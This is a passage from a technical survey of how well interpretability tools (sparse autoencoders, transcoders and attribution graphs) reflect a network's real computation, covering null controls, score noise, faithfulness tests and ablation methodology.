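Sparse probing tests whether a concept chosen in advance can be read from a few latents. For a concept such as "this text is in French", researchers pick the latents whose average activation differs most between texts with and without it. They train a simple classifier on those latents and report its accuracy on new texts. A high score shows that the latents carry the information, but not that the network uses it. A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will also contain some that match a concept by chance.

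Causal editing comes closest to testing how the network works. In the RAVEL test, researchers encode the token "Paris" with the SAE and replace some of its latent values with those from "Tokyo", using a trained mask to choose which ones. The network should then place Paris in Japan but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how often the target fact changes (cause) and how often other facts stay the same (isolation). An edit with no effect would therefore score 0.5, since it gets 0 for cause and 1 for isolation.

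An edit may succeed partly because of the mask, which is trained on examples of the task. Makelov and colleagues therefore also count how many latents an edit changes and measure how much of the activation it replaces, since replacing the entire vector can change the output too. For comparison, they built a dictionary using labels for one task, in which GPT-2 small must identify who receives an object in a sentence about two people. SAEs found interpretable latents for this task but gave less control than the labelled dictionary, even when trained on sentences from the task.

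### SAEs trained on random networks

The labelled dictionary shows how high a score can go, and a null control shows what score is possible when there is nothing meaningful to learn. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was fully trained, and another had its weights from before training. In a third, they replaced the weights with random numbers of similar size, and in a fourth they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input). As another control, they fed the trained network random noise in place of the token embeddings, so a repeated token got a different vector each time.

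Heap and colleagues scored descriptions with a variant of automated interpretability called fuzzing. A language model receives texts with certain tokens marked and predicts from the description whether those tokens activate the latent. For the largest model they tested, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random networks. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that interpretability scores differed between trained and random one-layer networks.

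The descriptions of latents in random networks were not necessarily wrong. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so a latent can respond to one particular word, and "the word *cat*" is then a short and accurate description. Heap and colleagues suggest that sparse structure in the input survives random processing. If the input is $\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{D}\mathbf{z}$, where $\mathbf{z}$ is a sparse list of feature strengths and the columns of $\mathbf{D}$ are feature directions, then multiplying by random weights $\mathbf{W}$ gives

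$$\mathbf{W}\mathbf{x} = (\mathbf{W}\mathbf{D})\mathbf{z}.$$

The sparse list stays the same even though the directions change. In the paper's small experiments, random networks with non-linear steps also seemed to make unstructured inputs easier to encode sparsely. The paper leaves open which effect matters more in language models.

Token entropy did separate the trained network from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its activation that fell on each token $t$, then the entropy $-\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained network, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random networks, it was lower and did not rise in this way.

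Heap and colleagues' result shows that a high average interpretability score is not enough to conclude that an SAE has found something the network learned. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. The result may also depend on the data. In an earlier study of chess, SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that any one concept appears only rarely in language, so sparse structure corresponds to meaning, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

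Besides random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other null controls, such as randomising a single block of the network, rotating its activations at random, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each isolates a different possible source of a high score. For instance, the version of Pythia with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else tests whether the embeddings alone are enough to produce a high score.

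### SAEs with frozen parts

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained network and randomised the surrogate instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted kinds. A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions throughout training. A frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which inputs activate each latent, while the thresholds and the decoder are trained. A soft-frozen decoder is trained, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.

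The paper's abstract reports that these baselines match full training, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But no single baseline got all three scores. The table gives averages over three training runs for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Causal editing |
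|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder scores well on probing but badly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder does the reverse. The frozen decoder in the table is not entirely random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. When the directions are drawn evenly from all possible directions, its probing score with one latent falls to 0.67.

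Full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and in 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs per SAE are too few to conclude that the remaining pairs are equal. At layer 19, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, about what an edit with no effect would get, so the test was unlikely to distinguish good SAEs from bad ones there.

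The soft-frozen decoder has more room to learn than its name suggests. A direction $\mathbf{d}$ at the limit of what the rule allows can be written as

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the random start and $\mathbf{u}$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training is free to choose $\mathbf{u}$. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random start typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given feature. Pointing $\mathbf{u}$ at the feature raises that to about 0.6, and to nearly 0.7 for whichever of the 73,728 latents happened to start closest.

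Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary feature lies within the permitted range of any latent is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen SAE must work by efficiently combining nearly random directions. The calculation shows that the SAE's latents almost certainly can't reach a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary feature, but they may still have learned something, since a similarity of 0.6 is about 29 times what chance gives.

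Their results suggest that this freedom matters. When they tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a completely frozen decoder it fell to about 0.56. Removing the freedom should have made little difference if training had not used it. But they also found that after 5 percent of training, most decoder directions in an ordinary SAE were still close to their random starts, while explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end. Much of the gain in reconstruction evidently comes from small adjustments.

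Freezing the decoder is also a weak test of scores that don't use the decoder. Probing and automated interpretability depend only on when latents are active. The encoder determines this, and in a frozen-decoder SAE it is fully trained. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. Chanin also tested a version with random weights, tuned to the same L0 as the original.

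| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Shuffling destroyed the SAE's ability to edit but left its interpretability and probing scores unchanged. An SAE with a frozen encoder or random weights is a fairer baseline for those two scores, and full training has a clear advantage over both. Only about 30 percent of the latents in Korznikov and colleagues' frozen-encoder SAE had an interpretability score above 0.7, while the average for the fully trained SAE was 0.90. However, the random SAE's probing accuracy of 0.74 would look respectable if compared only with guessing.

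Despite their headline figures, the frozen baselines show only that an SAE can score well on interpretability and editing even though its decoder directions cannot closely match most features. High scores therefore don't establish a match. Korznikov and colleagues say roughly the same. They call their work a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs, and advise researchers to report the gap between the SAE and each baseline separately for every score.

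### Noise in the scores

A small difference between two scores matters only if the test is precise enough to detect it. Chanin audited six tests from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE evaluations, and began by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. The seed affects, for example, which latents or texts a test samples. From the standard deviation $s$ of the five results, Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each must differ by about $3.9s$ for us to be reasonably confident that the difference is real.

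| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing (RAVEL) | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing on 113 data sets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing on 5 data sets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The interpretability figure is for a sample of 1,000 latents. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 and scored each SAE once. When Chanin used 200, the standard deviation was 0.010, so the gap of 0.03 found by Korznikov and colleagues is hard to distinguish from noise.

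Chanin recommends abandoning the last two scores in the table. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a classifier that has learned a misleading shortcut, for example because every doctor in its training data was male. Researchers switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the accuracy lost to the shortcut this restores. Targeted Probe Perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the latents that matter most to one classifier, then subtract the average damage to the other classifiers from the damage to that one.

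Both scores can fall as an SAE trains. With 50 or more latents switched off, Targeted Probe Perturbation declined during training for all four SAEs that Chanin followed. Spurious Correlation Removal declined for two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 latents. Someone who trusted these scores would sometimes stop training early or choose a barely trained SAE over a finished one. The declines may be accurate, because an objective that rewards mixed features could make latents worse as training proceeds, but Chanin's tests with planted features make this explanation less convincing. Spurious Correlation Removal ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones, and with 500 latents switched off, SAEs that matched the planted features better tended to score lower.

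### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers mostly use these scores to choose between slightly different designs. To see how well that works, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three random seeds for each, and scored them at nine points during training. For each score, Chanin calculated how much of the variation came from the choice of variant:

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

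Here $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance between the averages of the four variants, $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance between seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ the variance during a single training run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. They were three measures of reconstruction, the proportion of latents still in use, causal editing, and two versions of probing on 113 data sets. For nine scores, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds, although this would often happen by chance with four variants.

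The four variants may have been about equally good, in which case a score shouldn't be expected to separate them. When Chanin compared SAEs with much larger differences, the scores ranked them moderately similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). Among the four similar variants, the average was 0.08. Still, if a researcher runs one of the weaker tests once on similar SAEs, the winner will depend largely on the seed.

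Reconstruction error was the most repeatable score and the best at separating SAEs, but the planted-feature tests in the previous section showed that it can be lower for the wrong dictionary. A repeatable score may still measure the wrong thing. For example, the sum of an SAE's encoder offsets would be the same every time and differ between almost any two SAEs, but it has no known connection to whether latents match features.

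Chanin tested probing scores on artificial data, where the planted features are known. Scores were generally higher when the SAE's dictionary matched those features more closely, with rank correlations of 0.49 to 0.87 when the classifier used 16 latents and the SAE was large enough to include those features. But on the simplest tasks almost every SAE scored above 0.99, although their average similarity to the planted features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing is therefore better for identifying poor SAEs than for ranking good ones. Chanin could not run this check on automated interpretability, which needs real text, or on RAVEL, which needs a real language model to edit.

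## Does the surrogate reach its answer in the same way as the network?

A surrogate can produce the same outputs as the network through different steps, and the sparsity penalty that makes surrogates readable sometimes favours this. Researchers look for such differences by changing internal values or trying new kinds of input, then checking whether the surrogate and the network respond in the same way.

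### Same outputs, different steps

Two sorting programs can return the same sorted list even though one swaps neighbouring items and the other repeatedly splits the list and merges the pieces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, uses this comparison to explain mechanistic faithfulness. A surrogate is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its output by the same steps as the original network. Papers on circuits often use "faithfulness" alone to mean the weaker property of reproducing the network's outputs.

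Olah worries more about transcoders, which model what a network computes, than about sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which model what it represents. An SAE's latents are one way of describing an activation vector, and Olah considers any such description valid if people can understand the latents and the latents account for the activations. This is a little generous, since the SAE in the knife example had a weapon latent that missed every knife. A transcoder is a rule for turning a layer's input into its output, and a wrong rule can fit all the training data and then fail on other inputs.

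Transcoders can diverge only so far from the network's method, because each is trained to match the output of a single MLP. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every operation would probably be the same program. But a transcoder can match a layer's output and still compute it differently, as Olah's toy model shows.

### A transcoder that memorises an input

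The network in the toy model calculates the absolute value of every number in its input, using two ReLU units for each:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

The first unit passes on positive numbers, and the second makes negative numbers positive. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learned almost exactly the same units as the network.

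Olah then made 5 percent of the inputs identical, using the vector $\mathbf{p} = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$. The transcoder now learned an extra latent that contributes

$$\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{x} - b)$$

to the output, where $\lambda$ and $b$ are learned numbers. This latent recognises $\mathbf{p}$ and outputs $\mathbf{p}$. The network has no such unit and treats each dimension separately. The transcoder's latents for the first three dimensions had also changed, so that they stayed off when the input was $\mathbf{p}$.

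Sparsity explains the change, because the network's own method needs three active latents for $\mathbf{p}$, while the memorising latent is enough by itself. The table shows the first three outputs for $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, with the other latents off.

| Input | Network | Memorising latent |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |

The transcoder is exactly right on the repeated input but wrong on inputs close to it. This is objective error in the three-way split of risk, because the loss is lower for the memorising latent than for the network's own method.

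A transcoder forms latents that memorise specific inputs only if those inputs are repeated and training encourages sparsity. Olah varied both and found that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determined how much the transcoder memorised, so more repetition can make up for weaker pressure. Such latents are not always mistakes, because language models memorise some texts and a faithful transcoder should have latents for those. But we cannot tell from the latent alone whether the network memorised the text or only the transcoder did.

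### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Near $\mathbf{p}$, the network and the memorising latent respond differently to small changes. The Jacobian, a table of slopes, describes these responses. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $j$. For the first three dimensions at $\mathbf{p}$, the two Jacobians are

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

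Olah's proposed remedy is Jacobian matching, which adds the squared differences between the entries to the training loss:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2 .$$

In the example this penalty is 6, because six entries differ by 1. Calculating whole Jacobians would be far too expensive for a large network, so Olah estimates the penalty from random vectors $\mathbf{v}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{v}}\; K\,\|J_{\text{MLP}}\mathbf{v} - J_{\text{TC}}\mathbf{v}\|_2^2 .$$

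Each $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction in which to nudge the input, and $J\mathbf{v}$ is the resulting change in the output. If the vectors have length 1, $K$ is the number of input dimensions. Adding this penalty removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the three dimensions still differed slightly from the network's units.

A transcoder can match the network's Jacobian without computing as the network does. For example, the latent $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.99)$ has a slope of 1 at $x = 1$, like an ordinary unit, but a value of only 0.01. It can therefore correct the Jacobian while adding very little to a sparsity penalty on the sum of the latents. Olah saw transcoders learn latents of this kind, with large weights and very negative offsets. A sparsity penalty based on the tanh function helped. Because tanh rises quickly and then levels off, it penalises a barely active latent more relative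 to a strongly active one. Olah also suggests penalising each latent's own contribution to the Jacobian.

A perfect Jacobian match may not be desirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help represent other features, activating that feature produces one large response in the Jacobian and about nine small ones. Olah regards the small ones as side effects of superposition that a transcoder need not copy. The note describes all these results as very preliminary and does not present Jacobian matching as the ideal solution.

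### How closely real transcoders follow their layers

Transcoders for language models poorly match the slopes of the layers they replace. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of a transcoder and of the MLP it replaces in Gemma 3 4B, treating each Jacobian as one long vector. The similarity was about 0.3 at layer 22. By the same measure, the memorising latent above would score 0.58 in its three dimensions. Nearly all of the transcoder's similarity to the MLP came from latents that closely match a single MLP neuron. The remaining latents together had a similarity of only about 0.05.

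Superposition should cause some mismatch, and slopes describe only small changes. Still, 0.05 is so low that most of these latents probably don't copy steps in the MLP. The latents that resemble neurons do matter, since removing the contributions of one group of them cut accuracy on an addition test from 94.3 to 30.6 percent.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a replacement from the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones and training a linear correction to their output. It reproduced the MLP's output less accurately than transcoders did, but it changed the network's predictions less. Some of the transcoders' gain in reconstruction accuracy therefore has little effect on the network's behaviour.

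Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model on children's stories, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so that they could compare latents with known units. These MLPs already have the form of a transcoder, so a transcoder with 8,192 latents and 8 active could copy one exactly. The trained transcoder had a normalised error of only 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output direction and the closest one in the transcoder was 0.71. An SAE trained on the same MLP's output reached 0.47, so learning the computation helped. The average gives rarely active neurons the same weight as common ones, which may be why it is so much worse than the reconstruction error suggests.

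### Replacing every MLP

Small differences add up when researchers replace all of a network's MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues did this in their circuit-tracing work with cross-layer transcoders, whose prediction for the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} \mathbf{W}^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'} .$$

Here $\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$ holds the latents at layer $\ell'$, and each pair of layers has its own decoder weights. The largest version for an 18-layer language model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. With all the MLPs replaced, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 percent of test prompts. The prompts were harder than average because the researchers kept only those the original answered correctly with less than 80 percent confidence. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a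 Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59 percent for GPT-2 small.

One reason for the low agreement is that each transcoder was trained on the original network's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that earlier transcoders have already distorted. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) shows this effect in an image classifier. Replacing the last two layers' outputs for the image patches changed 2.5 percent of predictions, while replacing those of all twelve layers changed 35.2 percent. When *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced 32 MLPs at once in an image generator, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in textures and small objects.

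Further training can reduce the accumulated error. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaced all 48 attention and MLP weight matrices of GPT-2 small with sparse versions, then fine-tuned them, which lowered the prediction loss from 3.90 to 3.44. This fine-tuning is calibration, and the lower loss is not evidence that the replacement reaches its predictions by the same steps as GPT-2.

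### Why error nodes guarantee agreement

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues use the local replacement model from the first section, which adds back the transcoders' errors and freezes attention and the normalisation scaling factors. Every layer then produces its original output whatever the transcoders predict, even if they always predict zero, so exact agreement with the network is not evidence of faithfulness.

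The researchers draw an attribution graph from this local replacement model. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the errors and the possible outputs, and its edges show how much each node contributes directly to another. An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains it. If the transcoders always predicted zero, everything the MLPs contribute would come from error nodes. Something close to this happened with a request for malware disguised by scrambled capital letters and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

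The replacement score measures how much of the prompt's influence on the output avoids error nodes. On one example prompt, it was 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for ordinary per-layer transcoders. Developers now use this score to compare designs. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for example, reports an improvement of 0.04 from letting the number of active latents vary between layers. A high score means that latents account for most of the surrogate's computation, but that computation may still differ from the network's.

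Because attention is frozen, the graph also can't explain why the model attends to a particular word. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a language model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it had followed "Aunt". *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) also replaces attention layers with sparse modules, which could help fill this gap, but those modules explained less of the variance in the middle layers.

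Even when a surrogate has no error terms, matching the network's outputs cannot show that it contains all the network's mechanisms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) looked for a certain kind of circuit in a language model with 0.6 billion weights and did not find it. The paper rules out poor transcoders as the reason for not finding it, because the replacement model's next token matched the original's 98.7 percent of the time. But transcoders could predict the same tokens through a different mechanism and leave out the circuit.

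### Testing a graph by changing the original network

An attribution graph is a set of hypotheses, and Ameisen and colleagues tested them by changing latents in the original network. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one pathway working out the last digit and others estimating the size of the sum. The researchers set the latents for "ends in 6" to the negative of their normal value. The last-digit pathway weakened, the size estimates stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, which supports the graph's division into pathways.

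Some of these confirmations are almost guaranteed. Suppose the graph shows latent A exciting B, B exciting C, and C promoting a word. With attention frozen, A's direct effect on B is a multiplication by fixed weights, so weakening A almost has to weaken B. The responses of C and the word are the real test of the graph. The researchers also usually changed several latents at once, chose the layer with the largest effect, and checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction. They describe this validation as very coarse.

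Their broader tests gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, they switched off latents one at a time and compared the effects on later latents with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original network. One layer later, the two effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Most of that error comes from the direction of the effect rather than its size, since even a perfectly scaled vector with a similarity of 0.8 has an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The differences grew considerably over further layers. Replacement models with larger dictionaries reproduced the network's outputs better but its responses to changes slightly worse.

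A change with no effect is also hard to interpret. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) found that switching off a single cross-layer latent usually had no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, only about 185 latents on average had any effect. The paper attributes this to redundancy, with other latents making up for the one switched off.

Goodfire's replication compared latents with a mechanism that researchers had already partly worked out. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain neurons in GPT-2 small promote years after 11 and suppress earlier ones, and they adjust when the starting year changes. The cross-layer latents also responded to large numbers and later dates, but some hardly adjusted to the starting year. The latent that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted 62 even when the war began in 1790. Several latents together may produce the right pattern, but then no single latent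 does what one of the neurons does.

### Shortcuts across layers

Cross-layer transcoders can also go wrong because an early latent can write directly to a much later layer. Ameisen and colleagues wanted these direct connections because a network may strengthen the same feature over several layers, and one latent can then represent all of it. They acknowledged that the connections could also hide steps the network actually takes.

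*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a research post from 2026, demonstrates this in a network built by hand. The network has four inputs, each true (+1) or false (−1), and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first layer has four units:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\;\; \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

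Exactly one of the first two units has the value 1 if a XOR b is true, and the other two do the same for c and d. The second layer adds the four units, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it outputs 1 only if both XORs are true.

The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer latents. Four of its first-layer latents each detected one of the four input combinations that make the answer true, and wrote the final answer directly. The transcoder had therefore replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. If an experimenter blocks the first layer's results from reaching the second, the network can no longer compute the answer, but the transcoder's latents would still give it, because they depend only on the inputs. Transcoders trained separately for each layer recovered the second step.

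The penalty favours shortcuts because it joins a latent's decoder directions for all layers into one vector and uses that vector's length. If a latent writes to four layers with length 1 in each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four separate latents, each writing to one layer with length 1, have a total length of 4. The post suggests adding up the lengths from the separate layers instead. A commenter who had tried this on a Qwen 3 model saw little change in how active latents were spread over the layers.

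Language models show signs of the same problem. In a cross-layer transcoder for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers at every layer. In two other cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron.

The two kinds of transcoder can also support different explanations. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and completes "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The per-layer graph includes latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These latents also activated on 11 of 20 newly written lists and on none of 20 control texts, and suppressing them made the network predict "selling" instead. The cross-layer graph has no such latents and suggests that the network only looks up memorised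 text. The experiment favours the per-layer account, but the post notes that the true circuit is unknown and that the per-layer transcoders may have added a step the network doesn't perform.

### Surrogates on new kinds of input

One reader of the post argued that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The reply was that two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods. Which view is right depends on the intended use. Any method that gives the right outputs is enough for predicting them, but monitoring or removing an intermediate step requires that the step exist in the network.

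Evidence that surrogates fail on unfamiliar inputs predates transcoders. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine where the network attends by keeping only the few dimensions in which those vectors vary most. With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. The dimensions they kept seemed to record little more than whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, which is often enough in easy cases.

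A surrogate can also perform better than the original network. When Friedman and colleagues made the network attend only to its highest-scoring position, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone who studied only the surrogate would have overestimated the network's performance on them.

They found similar gaps in models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though agreement did not fall on more deeply nested Java. The gap was largest for words that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head that seems to copy such words reduced agreement to 75 percent on Java and to as little as 61 percent on the other languages. The models were small, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time.

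A likely cause is that the dimensions with the most variation are not always the ones the network needs in hard cases. In an example from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), keeping two dimensions preserved a network's accuracy on an easy feature, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance with fewer than four.

Circuits made from a network's own components can fail on new inputs too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that they generalise poorly to examples chosen to break them, and that good average performance can hide failures on individual inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) takes circuits found on one version of a task and tests them on other versions. With one common discovery method, 4 of 59 circuits did no better than a fully disabled network,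 even on the version used to find them.

Choosing the circuit that best matches the network's outputs does not reliably solve this. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size and found pairs in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on new examples. In one setting, choosing the higher-scoring circuit from such a pair lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

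## Can interventions or proofs show that the surrogate matches the network?

Interventions can show that a surrogate's parts don't work as claimed, but different surrogates often pass the same test. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, which no experiment on a large network can do. So far, researchers have such proofs only for small networks and narrow tasks, or for networks they rebuilt to make a proof possible.

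### Deleting and swapping activations

Ablation removes part of a network's computation, usually by replacing an activation with a value that carries no information about the input. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check whether the output stays the same.

Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it takes on another input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a language model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Researchers store one component's activation on this prompt and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

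An interchange intervention adds a prediction to this procedure. Researchers write down an algorithm that they think the network follows and decide which part of the network holds each of its intermediate variables. They then give one variable the value it has on another input, make the corresponding swap in the network, and compare the two outputs. If the network and the algorithm respond alike to all such changes, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which they agree:

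$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Net}(b;\, H \leftarrow s) = \text{Alg}(b;\, v \leftarrow s)\big].$$

Here $b$ is the base input, which the network is processing, and $s$ is the source input, which supplies the swapped value. $H$ is the part of the network that supposedly holds the variable $v$, $N$ is the number of pairs tested, and the bracket equals 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise.

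The network with two copied units from the second section shows how these tests differ. Its input $x$ is 0 or 1, both hidden units copy the input ($h_1 = h_2 = x$), and the output is $y = \max(h_1, h_2)$. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so a circuit with only $h_1$ and a rival circuit with only $h_2$ both score 100 percent on ablation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, because either unit is enough to produce the output.

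Now take the hypothesis that $h_1$ carries $x$. It predicts that swapping $h_1$ will make the output equal to the source input.

| Base | Source | Predicted output | Output after swapping $h_1$ | Output after swapping both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction fails in the third row because $h_2$ still holds the old value of 1. Swapping $h_1$ alone gives the predicted output in 3 of 4 pairs, and swapping both units gives it in all 4. The 75 percent score for $h_1$ alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because a unit connected to nothing would score 50 percent, from the two pairs in which base and source are the same.

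The perfect score for the pair shows that the two units together carry $x$, but not how the network combines them. A network that computed $\min(h_1, h_2)$ or used only $h_1$ would also score 4 of 4. Swapping $h_1$ alone distinguishes these networks. The third row fails in the original network, the second fails in the network that takes the minimum, and none fails in the network that uses only $h_1$.

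### How the ablation method changes the score

The circuit with only $h_1$ scored 100 percent because we replaced $h_2$ with 0. If we replace $h_2$ with its average value, 0.5, the circuit outputs 0.5 when $x$ is 0, so it is exactly right on only one of the two inputs. If we use values of $h_2$ from other inputs, it is right in 3 of 4 combinations. The same circuit therefore scores 100, 50 or 75 percent, depending on how we replace $h_2$.

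Published circuits have the same problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six choices in an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to overwrite a component's output, a single connection or a whole path
- what value to put in
- at which tokens to do it
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
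- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it

No two of the seven well-known papers compared used the same combination of choices. In the same study's experiments, small changes to these choices greatly changed the scores of published circuits.

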